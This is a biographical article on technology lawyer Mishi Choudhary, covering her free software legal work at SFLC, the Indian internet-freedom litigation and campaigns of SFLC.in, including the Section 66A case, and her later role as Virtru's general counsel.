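# Mishi Choudhary: The Career and Public Views of a Technology Lawyer

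## Legal training and work at the Software Freedom Law Center in New York

Mishi Choudhary is a technology lawyer who trained in Delhi and New York and has practised in both India and the United States. For much of her career she worked at the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC), a New York non-profit that gives free legal help to free software developers, and she became its legal director. In 2010 she founded SFLC.in, a separate digital rights organisation in Delhi, and in 2022 she became general counsel of the data security company Virtru.

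The interest of the career lies in a combination. Open Magazine's *Mishi Choudhary, Technology Lawyer*, a 2017 profile in the Indian press, describes a practice devoted to online free speech and to free software. Free speech cases mostly set citizens against the state. Free software law is largely a matter of copyright licences, patents and the paperwork of small charities. Choudhary has worked on both, in two legal systems. (The profile also calls SFLC her own firm, which it never was.)

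Much of the published information about Choudhary's early years comes from biographical notes in conference programmes and on staff pages, which she or her employers probably wrote. Readers can check these notes against dated announcements, court filings and the records of the Linux kernel project.

### Free software and why its makers need lawyers

Free and open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. "Free" refers to freedom, not price. Copyright by default reserves copying to a program's author, so the freedom has to come from a licence. The best-known one, the GNU General Public License (GPL), comes from the Free Software Foundation, a Boston charity that has campaigned for software freedom since 1985. The GPL requires anyone who passes the program on to give the next person the same freedoms. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in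 Android phones and many servers, carries this licence.

From 2007, SFLC sued a series of companies to enforce the GPL on behalf of the developers of BusyBox, a set of small utilities. The companies had built BusyBox into routers and televisions without publishing the source code, which the GPL requires. Nearly all of them settled. Programmers also risk infringing patents, even if they have copied nothing, because a patent covers a method, while copyright covers the text of a program. Trademarks matter because a project that lets everybody copy its code may still want a say over who uses its name.

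Many projects also want charitable status so that they can take donations, but the US tax authority does not always agree that writing free software is charitable. It refused one SFLC client, the software maker Yorba. A blog entry on the case, among the Software Freedom Law Center's *Posts tagged "Mishi Choudhary"*, complains of long delays in such decisions and of the tax authority's growing hostility to free software. SFLC lawyers' daily work followed from these needs. FOSDEM's *Aaron Williamson*, a conference profile of one of Choudhary's colleagues, lists licensing, trademark policy, setting up non-profits and litigation.

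Eben Moglen, a law professor at Columbia, launched SFLC in February 2005 with a pledge of $4 million from Open Source Development Labs, an industry group that supported Linux. Moglen had come to law from programming, and designed programming languages at IBM from 1979 to 1985, according to SFLC's *Staff* page. In 1991 he represented Philip Zimmermann, whom the US government threatened with prosecution over the encryption program PGP, and two years later he began working with Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Moglen expected SFLC's lawyers to move on quickly, and thought 20 to 30 might pass through in the first five years, but Choudhary stayed far longer. A version of the staff page from after her departure lists Moglen as the only lawyer.

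### From Delhi to Columbia

Choudhary had wanted to study medicine but took a bachelor's degree in political science and then a law degree, both at the University of Delhi. BW Legal World published *In Conversation with Mishi Choudhary, Managing Partner* to mark her place on its 2020 list of lawyers under 40. In the interview, she recalls that a class on Indian government and politics at the university's Hindu College introduced her to the text of the Constitution. She then attended the university's Campus Law Centre and practised for "a few years" in the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court of India. She names Neeraj Kishan Kaul, her first boss, as a lifelong mentor.

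Only the outline of her litigation work in those years is known. An early staff note on opensource.com, headed *Mishi*, says that she worked in several barristers' chambers on commercial disputes, arbitration, property, information technology, trademarks and copyright, and constitutional and administrative law. The note names no cases, but the range is that of a general litigator, with intellectual property as one part of her work.

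After studying briefly in Europe, she went to Columbia Law School for a master's degree in law, on a fellowship from SFLC. Choudhary calls herself the first "Open Source Fellow", while SFLC has called the award its International Fellowship and, later, its Graduate Fellowship. All the accounts agree she was the first to hold it. According to the opensource.com note, she was also a Stone Scholar, an academic honour at Columbia.

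The interview says little about why she turned from general litigation to free software, beyond listing Stallman among the people who inspire her and Moglen as her other lifelong mentor. In the Software Freedom Law Center's *Mishi Choudhary Departs SFLC* (2022), she thanks Moglen for opening to her the world of "collaborative production and Internet Freedom". By that account, she came to free software through Moglen, her teacher. The account is retrospective and comes from a farewell notice, where people customarily thank their boss, but nothing contradicts it.

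### Posts, clients and dates

It is unclear exactly when she joined SFLC. The farewell notice from August 2022 gives her start date as 2006 but her length of service as 17 years, which would put her start in 2005, the year SFLC opened. For a talk in Chennai, the Software Freedom Law Center's *Legal Services For Free and Open Source Software (FOSS) Developers in India* (2010) gave a biography in which she started work at the New York office only after finishing the fellowship.

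Both versions could be true. In an August 2010 release, the Software Freedom Law Center (2010) dated its work in India to 2006, and Choudhary, then a Delhi litigator, may have helped with it before she left for Columbia. This is a guess. The years of her degrees would settle it, but none of these notes gives them. The evidence is firm from December 2008, when the Software Freedom Law Center's *SFLC Receives Grant for Work in India* (2008) named her as founding director of a planned Indian branch.

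Her next steps are better documented. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Mishi Choudhary promoted to Director of International Programs* (2011) records that the center created the post of Director of International Programs in June 2011 and promoted her to it from counsel. The Internet Governance Forum's *Choudhary*, a speaker profile from about 2012, still gives her that title.

Sources give two dates for when Choudhary became legal director, July 2013 and 2015. The Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC) gives 2015 in its farewell notice. Its *News and Activities* page for that year calls her Legal Director in an item about an award, so she held the post by autumn 2015, but this is consistent with either date. The two court briefs she signed in 2014 don't include job titles. The 2015 date deserves some preference because it comes from her employer, though SFLC recorded it seven years later, in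 a notice that miscounts her years of service.

The kinds of work Choudhary did in New York are easier to establish than the details. The August 2010 release lists non-profit organisation, GPL enforcement, the registration and defence of trademarks and copyrights, and patent re-examinations. In a re-examination, which a member of the public can request, the patent office reviews a patent it has already granted. When a bill in Congress threatened to abolish such requests, the Software Freedom Law Center told the Senate Judiciary Committee that they were the public's only effective protection against long-standing mistakes by the office.

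The client list in the farewell notice includes Debian, a volunteer-made operating system; the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains many programs for servers and data analysis; OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic; the Free Software Foundation; the Linux Foundation; and the cryptocurrency project Ethereum. A 2016 speaker's note, re:publica's *Mishi Choudhary*, calls her the "primary legal representative" of many of the most significant free software projects. The Free Software Foundation and Apache were SFLC clients by 2010, so she must have inherited some of these relationships. Only SFLC and Choudhary have described how much of each client's work she did herself.

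The international programme grew out of work in India. A grant from George Soros's Open Society Institute paid for a tour in December 2008, on which Choudhary and Moglen were to meet officials and industrialists and attend a conference in Kerala, where the state government had adopted free software in schools. They were also working with other groups on a legal response to what SFLC called software patenting "experiments" in the Indian Patent Office. Choudhary returned to this subject in September 2010 in a Delhi talk on "patent-breaking", announced in the Software Freedom Law Center's *A Legal Strategy for Pro-Commons Activism* (2010). By 2011 the programme also included work with the European Commission and advice to governments on free software licensing and policy.

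### Mediating for the Linux kernel

SFLC credits Choudhary with founding its code of conduct practice, which helped projects write and administer rules for how contributors treat one another. These projects have a particular need for such rules because thousands of people, employed by rival companies or by nobody, criticise each other's code on public mailing lists and have no common employer to deal with abuse.

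The Linux kernel developers adopted a standard code of conduct in September 2018, and it drew criticism at once. Otter Technology's *Linux kernel hastily adopts standard Code of Conduct* (2018) pointed out that reports went to the project's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, and that the code gave no way to reach some board members without the others. Someone who distrusted one member therefore had no obvious place to report a problem.

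An outside mediator closes part of that gap. The *Linux Kernel Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct Interpretation*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes a committee of volunteers and a professional mediator who acts as a neutral third party. A person with a complaint can write to the mediator alone, as can a developer who is unsure how to handle a situation and doesn't want to make a formal report. The committee keeps reports private and looks for a resolution that everyone involved can accept. According to the documentation, most reports come from misunderstandings about how kernel development works and about a maintainer's right to reject code, and the committee resolves them by explaining the process.

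If persuasion fails, the committee can seek a public apology and then recommend a ban of up to one full development cycle. The advisory board must approve a ban by two thirds of those voting, and committee members who also sit on the board do not vote. The developers have revised this text since Choudhary's time, so some of these procedures may be newer than her service.

Choudhary's mediation for the Linux kernel project is the best independently documented part of her work at SFLC. The project's *Code of Conduct* (2020) page lists her as one of four committee members, with the developers Kristen Accardi, Shuah Khan and Greg Kroah-Hartman. In September 2022 Khan proposed replacing Choudhary's name with Joanna Lee's as "conflict mediator" in the documentation. When another developer asked why, Khan (2022) replied that Choudhary could not continue because of her current commitments. SFLC had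 announced Choudhary's departure about a week earlier. A later version of the *Code of Conduct* page lists Lee in her place, so biographies that still call Choudhary a current member are out of date. SFLC also states that she mediated for "many others", but there is no similar independent record of this, perhaps because such work is confidential.

### The Supreme Court briefs

Choudhary is listed on two amicus briefs to the US Supreme Court from 2014. Amicus briefs are written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. On both, Moglen is counsel of record, the lawyer formally responsible for the filing. Choudhary is listed second and their colleague Jonathan Bean third, but the briefs do not show who wrote which parts.

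*Alice v. CLS Bank* was about software patents. The ACLU's *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* explains that the patents covered using a third party, through a computer program, to settle accounts between financial institutions with less risk. US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, so the Court had to decide whether running such an idea on a computer made it patentable.

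In *Amicus Curiae*, their brief of 27 February, Moglen, Choudhary and Bean (2014) asked the Court to make the "machine or transformation" test decisive for inventions implemented on computers. Under that test, a process qualifies for a patent only if it needs a special-purpose machine or turns some material into a different state or thing. A program on an ordinary computer does neither, but a method of moulding rubber that uses a program qualifies because it cures the rubber. The Court upheld such a patent in 1981.

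They argue that source code is a list of steps for people to read, no different in kind from steps written in pencil on paper. Those steps are algorithms, which are abstract ideas, and combining a thousand unpatentable ideas does not make them patentable. They also argue that because theorems build on earlier theorems, patents on mathematics would result in less mathematics, and that the same is true of software. As evidence, they cite the web, Linux and much of what runs the internet, which came from people who sought no patents. They further argue that software patents threaten free speech, because copyright leaves ideas free and allows fair use, but patent law has no fair use exception. If a patent could cover a program by itself, publishing source code might infringe it, even though anyone may lawfully reprint the patent, which describes the same steps in other words.

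The difficulty for the brief was the Court's own decision in *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), which called the test a useful clue but declined to make it the only one, partly out of concern for future inventions. Moglen and colleagues reply that the Court had never considered a program patentable if it failed the test, and that the Court could amend the rule if such a program turned up. Their reply is fair on the question of certainty, but their historical argument is weaker than it looks. The success of free software shows that great software can be developed without patents, but patents may still have helped the companies that held them.

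In June 2014 the Court ruled unanimously for CLS Bank, but it applied a more flexible test instead of the bright line. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Amicus Curiae* (2014) resource page counted 41 amicus briefs in the case, 18 of them on CLS Bank's side. The Open Source Initiative, one of the two organisations that joined SFLC's brief, confirms in *OSI joins FSF in amicus brief in Alice v. CLS Bank* that SFLC drafted it.

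The second brief, of 8 December 2014, concerned copyright. Google had copied some 7,000 lines of declarations from Oracle's Java language into Android so that programs written in Java would run there. An appeals court held that copyright protected those lines. In *Amicus Curiae*, Moglen, Choudhary and Bean (2014) took the unusual position that the ruling was wrong but the Supreme Court should leave it alone. They compared the declarations to the rules of chess, which nobody can own. But they argued that nothing real was at stake, because the ruling would bind few other courts and Google could have had the same code at no charge under the GPL. The argument about the GPL is hard to accept, because the licence grants its freedoms on conditions that Google had chosen to avoid and, as they concede, Google never raised it as a defence at trial.

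The Court declined the case in 2015, took it up later, and ruled for Google in 2021 on fair use grounds. SFLC filed another brief in January 2020, when Choudhary was legal director, but its *News and Activities* entry on that brief does not list who signed it.

Biographies of Choudhary repeat the claim that she is the only lawyer in the world with her name on briefs before both the US and Indian Supreme Courts in a single Term, the court's working year. The 2016 re:publica note makes the claim "as of 2015", and later versions change the date to 2017. The Google brief belongs to the US Term that opened in October 2014, and in March 2015 the Indian court ruled on Section 66A, the online speech law that Choudhary had helped to challenge. Both appearances fall within one Term if the Indian case is counted for as long as it was pending, not by its filing date, but these dates don't show that she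 was the only lawyer to do this.

The claim that she is the "only" such lawyer comes from her own publicity and is harder to verify. Someone would have to compare the names on every brief in both courts, including the dozens of amicus briefs that a single large American case attracts, and the biographies that repeat the claim cite no such search. It may be true, since few lawyers hold licences in both countries and fewer work on constitutional cases in each.

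## Founding SFLC.in and arguing for internet users in India

SFLC.in grew out of the work Choudhary was already doing in India for SFLC. SFLC had planned to use its 2008 grant from the Open Society Institute to open an Indian branch, but the organisation that opened in 2010 was legally separate, registered under the Societies Registration Act of 1860. That Act requires at least seven people to sign up to a new society, so Choudhary was its founder in the sense that she started and led it. It is unclear how much of the 2008 grant reached the new society, which donors support today.

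In practice the two organisations stayed close. They shared a name and a commitment to free software, and Choudhary worked for both. This is probably why Open Magazine mistook them for a single firm of hers, though she founded only the Delhi organisation.

SFLC.in brings together lawyers, policy analysts, technologists and students. Like SFLC, it gives free legal help to software developers, but it also works for ordinary internet users, and its best-known case was not about software licences.

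### Section 66A and the arrests

In 2008, Parliament added Section 66A to the Information Technology Act, making it a crime to send anything "grossly offensive" or of "menacing character" by computer or phone. The section also covered persistent false messages meant to cause annoyance, insult or ill will, and emails meant to annoy people or mislead them about the sender. The maximum sentence was three years in prison. The Act did not define "annoyance" or "grossly offensive".

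Police used the section against ordinary political speech. In November 2012 they arrested two young women near Mumbai over a Facebook post about the city's shutdown after the death of Bal Thackeray, a powerful local politician. Earlier that year police had arrested Ambikesh Mahapatra, a professor, for circulating a cartoon of the chief minister of West Bengal, as Media Defence's *Milestone Judgment for Internet Freedom in India* recounts.

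Shreya Singhal, a law student, took the Mumbai arrests to the Supreme Court in a case named after her. The Court heard it with nine others, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, a research group in Bangalore. Some of India's best-known advocates appeared for the petitioners, who included two campaigning groups, Common Cause and the People's Union for Civil Liberties, and an association of internet companies.

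Their main argument rested on the Constitution, which protects free speech in Article 19(1)(a) and lists in Article 19(2) the only grounds on which the state may restrict it, such as public order, defamation and incitement to an offence. Annoyance and inconvenience are not among them. According to SFLC.in's account of the hearings, *Supreme Court hearing on IT Act petitions*, Singhal's lawyer Soli Sorabjee asked what would remain of free speech if it depended on the subjective notions of whoever complained.

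### MouthShut and the takedown rules

Choudhary represented MouthShut.com, a site where consumers review products and businesses. Its petition, summarised in SFLC.in's *MouthShut.com (India) Pvt. Ltd. v. UoI*, challenged the government's 2011 rules on intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of websites for what their users post. The petition did not ask the Court to strike down Section 66A.

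Section 79 of the same Act protects a website from liability for its users' posts unless it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material and leaves it up. Under the 2011 rules, any "affected person" could write to the site to complain that a post was, for instance, disparaging, and the site then had 36 hours to act. If it refused, it risked having to answer for the post in court. The rule was especially bad for review sites, because almost every negative review disparages somebody.

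Shyam Divan, the senior advocate who argued the petition, told the Court that businesses had flooded MouthShut with legal notices and threatening calls about bad reviews, and were suing it across the country. Police also wrote to demand information about users, and one aggrieved person had sent a fake Supreme Court order. A judge, who can hear both sides, normally decides whether a review is defamatory. MouthShut could not do that, so its safest course was to delete the review, and the rules gave the reviewer no way to get it restored.

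Divan also argued, separately from free speech, that Parliament passed Section 79 to protect intermediaries and that a government may not use rules made under an Act to defeat the Act's purpose. He warned that companies would move to countries with clearer protection.

Choudhary's biographies often blur the petitions together. Asia Society's *Mishi Choudhary (Class of 2015)* calls her one of the lead counsels in the case that ended Section 66A, and Open Magazine describes her similarly. Media Defence, a charity that gave money and legal advice for the litigation, partly supports this. It describes her side as counsel to one of the petitioners and quotes her saying that its help added material to "our pleadings". But that petition was about takedowns, and the Supreme Court of India's *Record of Proceedings* (2015) for 25 February lists Divan, Biju K. Nair and Shagun Belwal, but not Choudhary,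 as MouthShut's lawyers.

That list covers a single day, and lawyers who prepare a case do not always appear in court. Nair later became a partner in Choudhary's firm. Most likely, Choudhary and her colleagues prepared the case on intermediary liability and Divan argued it. After the ruling, the Korean law professor Park Kyung-sin congratulated Choudhary and her colleague Prasanth Sugathan on the intermediary liability part, in an email that Tyre (2015) forwarded to another mailing list in *Victory for Manila Principles*.

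### The government's defence and the judgment

Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, did not defend the arrests and conceded that police had abused the section in some cases, but he argued that official misuse does not make a law invalid. His written submission described the section as a measure against cybercrime with no connection to free expression, according to *Section 66A Not for Curbing Freedom of Speech, Govt Says* (Seth and Apoorva, 2015), a report in the newspaper Mint. Sunil Abraham of the Centre for Internet & Society replied that, if so, the section was unnecessary and the Court should strike it down.

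Mehta had a better argument about the medium. A message online can reach far more people, far faster, than a pamphlet, and he said that Parliament might need loose wording to deal with new ways of harming others. The judges had some sympathy with this, remarking at the January 2015 hearings that a separate law for online speech might be justified as long as it stayed within Article 19(2).

On 24 March 2015 the Court struck down all of Section 66A. It distinguished discussion and advocacy, which the Constitution protects even when the views are unpopular, from incitement, which the state may punish, and found that Section 66A covered all three. The government had defended the section as a public order law, but it also applied to a message that annoyed one person and disturbed nobody else. The Court found the wording so broad that virtually any opinion could fall under it, as Human Rights Watch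 (2015) reported. The judges also refused to rely on the government's promise to apply the section reasonably, because a promise from one government does not bind the next.

MouthShut had asked the Court to quash the 2011 rules. The Court upheld the rules and Section 79 but narrowed both. A website now has "actual knowledge" only when it receives a court order or government notice, either of which must rest on a ground in Article 19(2). A letter of complaint from a business is no longer enough. Although the rules survived, MouthShut won most of what it needed to run its site.

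Some accounts overstate the win. Media Defence wrote that websites become liable only after a court order, and Park read the ruling the same way in an email. Both leave out that a government notice can also make websites liable, which later became the most disputed part of the ruling.

The petitioners lost outright on Section 69A, which lets the central government block websites. The Court upheld the section because it requires written reasons and procedural safeguards. Abraham, in *Shreya Singhal and 66A*, called the result "A Cup Half Full and Half Empty", which seems right because the ruling removed a crime and ended takedown by private letter, but left the government's powers over online content largely in place.

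Police kept opening cases under Section 66A for years after the 2015 ruling against it, even though that part of the ruling was clear. The People's Union for Civil Liberties had to go back to court, and in October 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered an end to these prosecutions.

The dispute over the wording on government notices has lasted longer. Officials now use Section 79 to send takedown notices directly to platforms through an online portal called Sahyog. The social media company X challenged this in March 2025. As JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains, X argued that Section 69A already provides a blocking procedure, with safeguards that the notices bypass. A judge of the Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge, and X appealed.

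In July 2026 the Supreme Court put the appeal on hold while it considered taking over this and related cases, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*. The government says that two high courts have drawn opposite conclusions from *Shreya Singhal*. The Tech Trace points out that one court ruled on what users may not post and the other on how platforms must remove it, so the conflict is smaller than the government claims.

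### Net neutrality and Free Basics

Three days after the *Shreya Singhal* judgment, India's telecom regulator opened a consultation on internet services that covered net neutrality. Under this rule, internet providers must not favour some online services over others by price or speed. More than a million people joined the campaign for the rule that April, many through a volunteer site, SaveTheInternet.in.

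Choudhary was part of this coalition, according to the Asia Society and to her candidate page for an election at IFEX, an international network of free expression groups. Neither describes her role, and credit is hard to divide among so many people. The government was already friendly to the idea. In May 2015 it told the Rajya Sabha (2015), the upper house of Parliament, that the internet owed its central place in the world to its open structure, which was equally accessible to everyone connected to it.

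Facebook's Free Basics was a harder case because it was free. Customers of one mobile network, Reliance Communications, could open a selection of simple websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. Most Indians were still offline, and Facebook argued that a few free services were better than none. Mark Zuckerberg compared the scheme to a public library, which helps people without holding every book. He also said that half of those who first came online through Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days. Any developer could join by meeting Facebook's technical conditions.

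Opponents objected that Facebook wrote those conditions. A start-up outside the scheme would have to compete with rivals that people could visit for free, and people who had never used the internet might think Facebook's selection was the whole internet. Campaigners pointed out that providers could help the poor without choosing websites for them, for example by giving everyone a small free data allowance to use on any site.

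In February 2016 the regulator banned providers from charging different prices for data based on its content, except in emergencies. This made Free Basics illegal because its data was free, and Facebook withdrew it from India within days. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2016* (2016) describes the order as the result of sustained digital advocacy. The order covered only pricing, but in 2018 the government approved wider rules that also cover blocking and slowing down internet traffic.

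Facebook's case was reasonable on its face, but the figure of one half came from the company and did not measure how many of those people would have come online anyway. The case weakened further in September 2016, when a new network, Reliance Jio, launched with months of free data for the entire internet and prices across the industry collapsed. The campaigners could not have counted on this in February. If data had stayed expensive, the ban would have hurt people who could afford no other access.

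### The patent office guidelines

SFLC.in campaigned on software patents, a subject Choudhary knew from New York. India's Patents Act excludes algorithms and "a computer programme per se" from patents. In 2005 Parliament dropped a government amendment that would have allowed patents on programs with a technical application to industry.

In August 2015 the patent office published guidelines for its examiners that would have allowed patents on many such programs after all. A new program on ordinary hardware could qualify if it changed how the hardware worked or performed. SFLC.in, other groups and some start-ups protested to the Prime Minister's office. They made the strong legal point that guidelines explain an Act to examiners and cannot change it. In December the patent office suspended the guidelines.

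Supporters of software patents answer that the words "per se" must limit the exclusion. They argue that Parliament excluded only programs as such, and that a program that makes a machine work better is a technical invention like any other. They add that most progress in computing now comes from new software on standard machines, so a test that requires new hardware excludes the most important inventions and pushes Indian inventors to seek patents abroad.

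The replacement guidelines of February 2016 contained such a test. If an invention's contribution lay in a program, examiners had to refuse the patent unless the applicant also claimed new hardware. This was stricter than the rule Choudhary and Moglen had proposed to the US Supreme Court in *Alice*. The rubber-moulding method that passed their test would probably have failed in India, because its press and computer were ordinary.

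SFLC.in's success lasted 16 months, until the patent office issued another version of the guidelines without the hardware test in June 2017. The law has also moved towards the other side. The exclusion is still in the Act, but the Delhi High Court held in 2019 that it does not cover inventions with a "technical effect", even if they are based on a program. The patent office's 2025 guidelines follow that approach.

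### Choudhary's departure and SFLC.in since 2017

Choudhary stopped running SFLC.in in 2017. SFLC.in's *Know Our Team* describes her as president and legal director until that year, "after which she resigned from the organization". Bar & Bench's *Mishi Choudhary launches Law & Policy practice*, a January 2018 report on her new law firm, says she had stepped down as executive and legal director but would stay on the governing body.

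The IFEX candidate page, which must date from after August 2022 because it mentions her departure from SFLC in New York, still lists her as a board member. SFLC.in's own list of its governing body does not include her. She may have left the board after the IFEX page appeared, or the page may repeat an old title. (The board's secretary is Faisal Farooqui, the founder of MouthShut and a former client of hers.) In either case, her executive role ended in 2017, and credit for SFLC.in's work and honours since then belongs to the organisation.

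One of its best-known projects is a public tracker of internet shutdowns, in which Indian authorities cut off mobile or fixed-line access to a whole area. Freedom House counted at least 23 reported shutdowns of local mobile internet between June 2015 and May 2016. Officials usually said they were preventing unrest, and sometimes cheating in exams. In 2016 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the state governments' powers to order shutdowns. The tracker matters because neither the home ministry nor the telecom department had records of shutdowns, as a parliamentary committee found in 2021. The IFEX page calls it the first such tracker in the world, but this is hard to check.

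As of 2026, SFLC.in also tracks censorship, court cases and AI regulation, and runs a network of lawyers who defend people's rights online. It has petitioned the Supreme Court to challenge Rule 16 of the 2009 website blocking rules, which the petitioners in *Shreya Singhal* had challenged without success. Rule 16 keeps blocking requests confidential, so people whose posts are blocked often cannot find out why and have little basis for an appeal.

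In November 2026 X told SFLC.in that it had received takedown requests, apparently from the Delhi Police, against 42 links, including SFLC.in's whole account and posts about online censorship. SFLC.in (2026) condemned the requests as unlawful and disproportionate, and went to the Delhi High Court with the Internet Freedom Foundation, which had also been targeted. Three days later, Jha reports in *Imposter misused Delhi Police name to get IFF, SFLC handles blocked*, X told the court that the notices came from an impostor and that the accounts would stay up. SFLC.in had tried to verify the notices, but its emails to the addresses on them bounced, and a police unit it approached had not replied by the time it filed its petition. When MouthShut produced the bogus court order in the Supreme Court in 2015, it described much the same problem, that websites required to act on official documents need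 a way to tell whether they are real.

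## Private practice, the move to Virtru, and recognition

In January 2018, shortly after she stopped running SFLC.in, Choudhary announced her own law firm, Mishi Choudhary and Associates, with offices in Delhi and Bangalore. A February 2017 profile had already quoted her as running a practice under that name, so the announcement probably marked an expansion. Her two partners, Biju Nair and Prasanth Sugathan, came from her public-interest work.

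### Advising companies

The new firm intended to serve companies and trade associations. Bar & Bench reported that it offered to plan their technology policy strategy, write comments, present evidence and prepare for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a government decision was lawful. SFLC.in had used similar methods against the patent office guidelines, but on behalf of the public. The new firm also had a team of engineers who specialised in open source software, and it offered general legal services to start-ups and larger businesses.

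Choudhary said that Indian companies were growing at unprecedented speed and needed lawyers who understood their business and could influence policy. After more than a decade working in New York and Palo Alto, she was glad to serve companies from her own country.

She already practiced privately in New York as a partner at Moglen & Associates, Eben Moglen's law firm. The Org, a career-profile website, dates the partnership from July 2013 to September 2022. It is a weak source, but her IFEX candidate page gives almost the same end date, August 2022. July 2013 is also the earlier of the two dates given for her appointment as SFLC's legal director, so she may have taken on both roles at once.

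In her 2020 interview with BW Legal World, Choudhary described her clients as technology companies, free software projects and businesses that use free software. Businesses need much the same advice as the projects, but to comply with licenses rather than enforce them. A lawyer who checks that a product complies with the GPL before it ships can save the manufacturer from a lawsuit like the ones SFLC brought over BusyBox. She also worked on data protection, sales contracts, code of conduct investigations and export controls, which affect software companies because many governments restrict the export of encryption.

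It is unclear whether the Indian firm still operates. She was its managing partner in 2020, but the biographies that Virtru, IFEX and SFLC.in have published since she changed jobs do not mention it. Two of them still refer to her "law practice in New York and New Delhi". The same phrase appears in an Asia Society profile from before August 2022, so it may be old text.

### General counsel of Virtru

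Virtru, a company in Washington, DC, that sells software for encrypting email and files, announced on 23 August 2022 that it had hired Choudhary as senior vice president and general counsel (Virtru, 2022). Unlike a law firm partner, who has many clients, a general counsel is the chief lawyer on one company's staff and is responsible for its contracts, disputes and legal compliance. General counsels also choose and supervise outside lawyers for large transactions. In 2025, for example, the law firm King & Spalding (2025) reported that five of its lawyers had advised Virtru when it raised $50 million from investors that year.

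Virtru also wanted Choudhary to help shape its open source strategy and develop its business around the world. Both tasks depended on the Trusted Data Format (TDF), which Will Ackerly invented at the US National Security Agency (NSA) before he co-founded Virtru.

Companies usually protect a file by guarding the place where they keep it, such as a server with a password. That protection ends when somebody emails the file to an outsider. TDF attaches the protection to the file itself:

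1. The sender's software encrypts the file with a new key.
2. It then encrypts that key so that only a particular server can recover it, and packs the result together with the file and rules about who may open it.
3. The recipient's software asks the server for the key.
4. The server checks the recipient's identity against the rules, and then releases the key or refuses.

Because each request goes through the server, the sender can withdraw access after sending the file. However, TDF cannot retrieve any text the recipient has already copied or any photographs they have taken of the screen.

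The recipient needs software that can read the format, so TDF becomes more useful as more programs support it. In 2022 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, already hosted the specification publicly, but the main users were governments. John Ackerly, Virtru's chief executive, said that Choudhary would help turn TDF from "primarily a government spec" into "a true international standard". A month earlier Virtru had launched OpenTDF, an open source project with code that developers can build into their own programs. Choudhary said she looked forward to growing its use among open source developers, many of whom she had represented. Those relationships were presumably part of her appeal to Virtru, since free software developers might otherwise be wary of a format that came from the NSA and had one company behind it.

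Virtru's progress since then is hard to measure. Its May 2025 announcement of a new chief technology officer (Virtru, 2025), which also ran as The Mainstream's *Virtru Names Wayne Chung as CTO to Drive Next Phase of Innovation*, describes TDF as an open standard that defence and intelligence agencies around the world are rapidly adopting. If that is accurate, TDF has spread to more countries, but mostly among the kind of users it already had. The word "standard" is weak evidence of progress, because the 2022 press release also called TDF "the open industry standard" in its closing description of the company, although Ackerly had described that status as a goal earlier in the same release.

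Virtru's customer numbers don't show wider adoption either. It claimed more than 7,000 customers in 2022, but the figure is "6,000+" in the May 2025 announcement and on an undated page, Virtru's *Meet Our Leadership Team, Board, and Investors*. The company may have changed how it counts customers, and some developers may use OpenTDF without buying anything. It is also unclear how much Choudhary has contributed to the format's spread.

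She is probably still Virtru's general counsel. SFLC.in's team page listed this as her current job in August 2026, although the text is undated and SFLC.in is not her employer. A 2026 list of advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, mentions only her work for SFLC and SFLC.in. This is weak evidence that she has left Virtru, because a list introducing experts on digital rights would be expected to emphasise that work.

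### The Harvard programme

Virtru's 2022 announcement credits Choudhary with an "Executive MBA/PLD" from Harvard Business School, and her IFEX candidate page lists only "Executive MBA". The Org uses the PLD's full name, Program for Leadership Development. Harvard does not award an executive MBA. The PLD, a course for mid-career managers that lasts several months, is a substantial qualification, but it leads to a certificate rather than a degree.

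Some accounts say she completed the course in 2023, although Virtru listed it in August 2022. She may have started it before joining the company and finished it afterwards, in which case the announcement was premature. The 2023 date could also be wrong.

### Outside posts and honours

Choudhary has kept her ties to digital rights groups while working for Virtru. She sits on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors agree on how companies should respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. In March 2026, GNI's *Board of Directors* page listed her among the civil society members as the representative of SFLC.in, although SFLC.in says she resigned in 2017.

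She is also one of 30 members of the Freedom Online Coalition's Advisory Network for 2026 to 2028, according to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group. The network advises the coalition's 41 member governments on subjects such as free expression, privacy and cybersecurity. The United States, a founding member, withdrew from the coalition in February 2026.

Her position at IFEX, the free expression network, is less certain. The Asia Society profile already described her as a board member before she joined Virtru, and SFLC.in's team page still does. She stood for election to the IFEX council at some point after August 2022, but it is unclear whether she won. Both pages also describe her, without giving dates, as an adviser to Global Freedom of Expression, a Columbia University project that collects and analyses court rulings on free speech.

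Most of her personal honours date from 2015 to 2017. The first was her selection as one of the Asia Society's Asia 21 Young Leaders, announced in July 2015 in SFLC's *Mishi Choudhary Named Asia 21 Young Leader by Asia Society* (2015). The Internet Society puts the number chosen that year at about thirty. Her biographies often call her one of "21 young leaders", which misreads the programme's name. The SFLC notice also calls her its legal director, so she held that post by mid-2015.

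In 2016 the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, admitted her to its Global Leadership Network through a fellowship for Indian leaders. In 2017 Open Magazine included her in a list of 50 people, under the label "Freedom Fighter". That year the Indian women's media site SheThePeople also gave her its Digital Women Award for social impact for her work with SFLC.in. In 2020 BW Legal World included her in its list of lawyers under 40.

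These honours show that she was well known in her field, but magazines and leadership programmes don't usually examine a lawyer's work closely. The opinion of people who needed her help is better evidence of its quality. When the Linux kernel developers were revising their code of conduct documents in October 2018, Kroah-Hartman publicly thanked her for agreeing to mediate. He wrote that she had long worked in open source communities, "many much more contentious than ours". He had reason to praise her because he was recommending her to sceptical colleagues, but he was also about to serve on the committee with her.

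In September 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, gave SFLC.in an award for defending digital freedoms, which Choudhary accepted on its behalf (SFLC.in, 2025). APC, an international network of internet rights groups, quotes her as saying in her speech that these freedoms "are fought for every day by people, by organizations, and by movements".

### Commercial and public-interest work together

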